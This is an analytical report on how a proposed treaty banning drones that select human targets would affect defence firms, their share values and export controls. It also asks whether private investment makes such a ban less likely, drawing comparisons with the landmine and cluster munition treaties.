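A treaty binds governments and affects companies through national laws and lost customers. If Germany joined a treaty based on the ICRC's proposal, it would have to stop its army from buying drones that select people as targets, and probably stop German firms from making them. If the United States stayed out, an American company could keep making such drones at home but could no longer sell Germany drones with that capability. A German rival might move the work to a country outside the treaty, as some Ukrainian firms have moved abroad to find investors and customers.

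Engineers would have to make fairly ordinary changes to the product. The drone would need a limit on its search area, a timer, and a way to end the attack safely when time ran out. The maker would have to record why the software chose each target and remove any target profile that matches a human body. Much of this resembles what the Senate's draft defence bill would have required, so a company that sells to the Pentagon may need to build some of it anyway. Explainability would be the hardest requirement to meet, because engineers often cannot say exactly why a neural network, the kind of software behind most image recognition, identified a shape as a tank.

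A treaty's effect on a company's share price depends on which countries join and how likely investors think a treaty is. Suppose a drone maker is worth $10 billion and 40% of that value depends on future sales of software that hunts for targets. If half of those sales would go to countries that join, a ban would cost the company $2 billion. Investors who see a 10% chance of such a ban should value the company only $200 million, or 2%, lower today. If the United States joined too, the ban would cost up to $4 billion, but investors probably consider that much less likely.

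Some companies might gain from a treaty. A firm that has already paid for careful testing and record-keeping would no longer lose sales to a cheaper rival that skipped both, at least in countries that joined. Investors also dislike rules that might change suddenly, and a treaty would settle some questions for years. But the ICRC's two proposed bans would prohibit products that a company cannot simply redesign, so firms with most of their research in those products have good reason to prefer a voluntary text.

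### Export controls

Export controls affect where a company can sell its drones, but most have little to do with autonomy. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 countries, began in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. Because the category is based on payload and range, it may include a large surveillance drone under constant human control, but it excludes a small drone that picks human targets by itself.

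The United States has loosened its reading of these rules twice. In 2020 it ended the near-automatic refusal of exports of large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h. In September 2025 the State Department said it would judge exports of advanced drones much as it judges exports of crewed fighter jets. The second change could help companies that make fast, jet-powered drones, such as Anduril and General Atomics. It makes some sense, because a reusable drone has more in common with an aircraft than with a missile, but it added no test of how much control people keep over the weapon.

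American companies still need a government licence to export armed drones, and the list of controlled military items includes flight-control software that lets drones operate as a swarm. Officials can attach conditions to each sale. For instance, they could approve a drone without its hunting mode, though a customer with good engineers might later write its own software.

The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its members to export weapons that they know will be used for war crimes, and requires them to refuse a sale if there is an overriding risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. The ICRC notes that the treaty covers autonomous weapons like any others. China joined in 2020, but the United States, Russia and India have not. Exporting governments judge the risk themselves, and may do so leniently when they are promoting a new arms industry.

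Ukraine has also begun to loosen its export controls. It stopped nearly all arms exports after Russia's invasion and announced in September 2025 that it would allow some again. Exports would bring orders to its underused drone factories, but they could also spread designs that changed quickly during the war, with fewer checks than peacetime buyers expect.

### Do private investors make a treaty less likely?

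Critics suspect that governments will resist a treaty more strongly as private investors put more money into autonomous weapons. A government may want to protect jobs or a national champion, or it may hear more often from the companies than from anyone else. An industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars also has much more to lose from a treaty than a very small one.

The growth of venture funding does not explain the opposition to a treaty well. The United States and Russia were already holding back the CCW talks in 2021, when Crunchbase counted only $3.9 billion of defence start-up funding worldwide. Russia has almost no venture-backed weapons industry, and India's is small. The United States went from supporting the 2023 resolution to opposing the 2026 one while its start-ups were growing fast, but the presidency also changed hands in that time, and the new administration has been more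 hostile to international agreements.

Governments can refuse to ban a weapon even when very little private money is at stake, as some did with the 1997 landmine treaty. Mines cost a few dollars each, and state factories made many of them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty mostly for military reasons. The United States, for example, wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea.

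Cluster munitions are a better test of whether commercial interests can prevent a ban, because large private companies made them. Several countries with such companies, including Germany, France, Britain and Spain, still joined the 2008 treaty banning the weapons. The Spanish manufacturer Instalaza later demanded about €40 million from its government for lost business. Its financial interest did not prevent the ban, but the company was small and very few jobs in Spain depended on its cluster bombs.

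These comparisons may understate the power of investors today. Textron also makes helicopters and business jets, so it could stop making cluster munitions without losing much, but a start-up that sells only drones cannot give up drones. However, the ICRC's proposal would leave most drones legal and ban only some of their modes, so cluster munitions are better compared with the hunting software than with the drones themselves. If that software is only a small part of a company's value, as it may be for Anduril, the company can give it up in countries that join a treaty. If investors are paying mainly for the expected move to full autonomy, the company will fight a treaty much harder.

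Fear of attack seems to affect states' positions on weapons treaties more than company interests do. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and Lithuania also left the treaty on cluster munitions. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and they wanted every means of defending their borders. None of them had a large private mine industry asking for the change. Public opinion apparently has less influence. Løvold reports that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, but respondents give up nothing by expressing support in a survey.

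Money may do more to prolong opposition to a treaty than it did to start it. The ICRC points out that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was widely used, as with blinding lasers in 1995. No army depended on those lasers then, and no company's valuation depended on selling thousands of them. By 2028, when the CCW's members next decide whether their rules will be binding, several armies will probably have trained with hunting drones, and the investors who paid for factories in 2026 will be waiting for orders to fill them.
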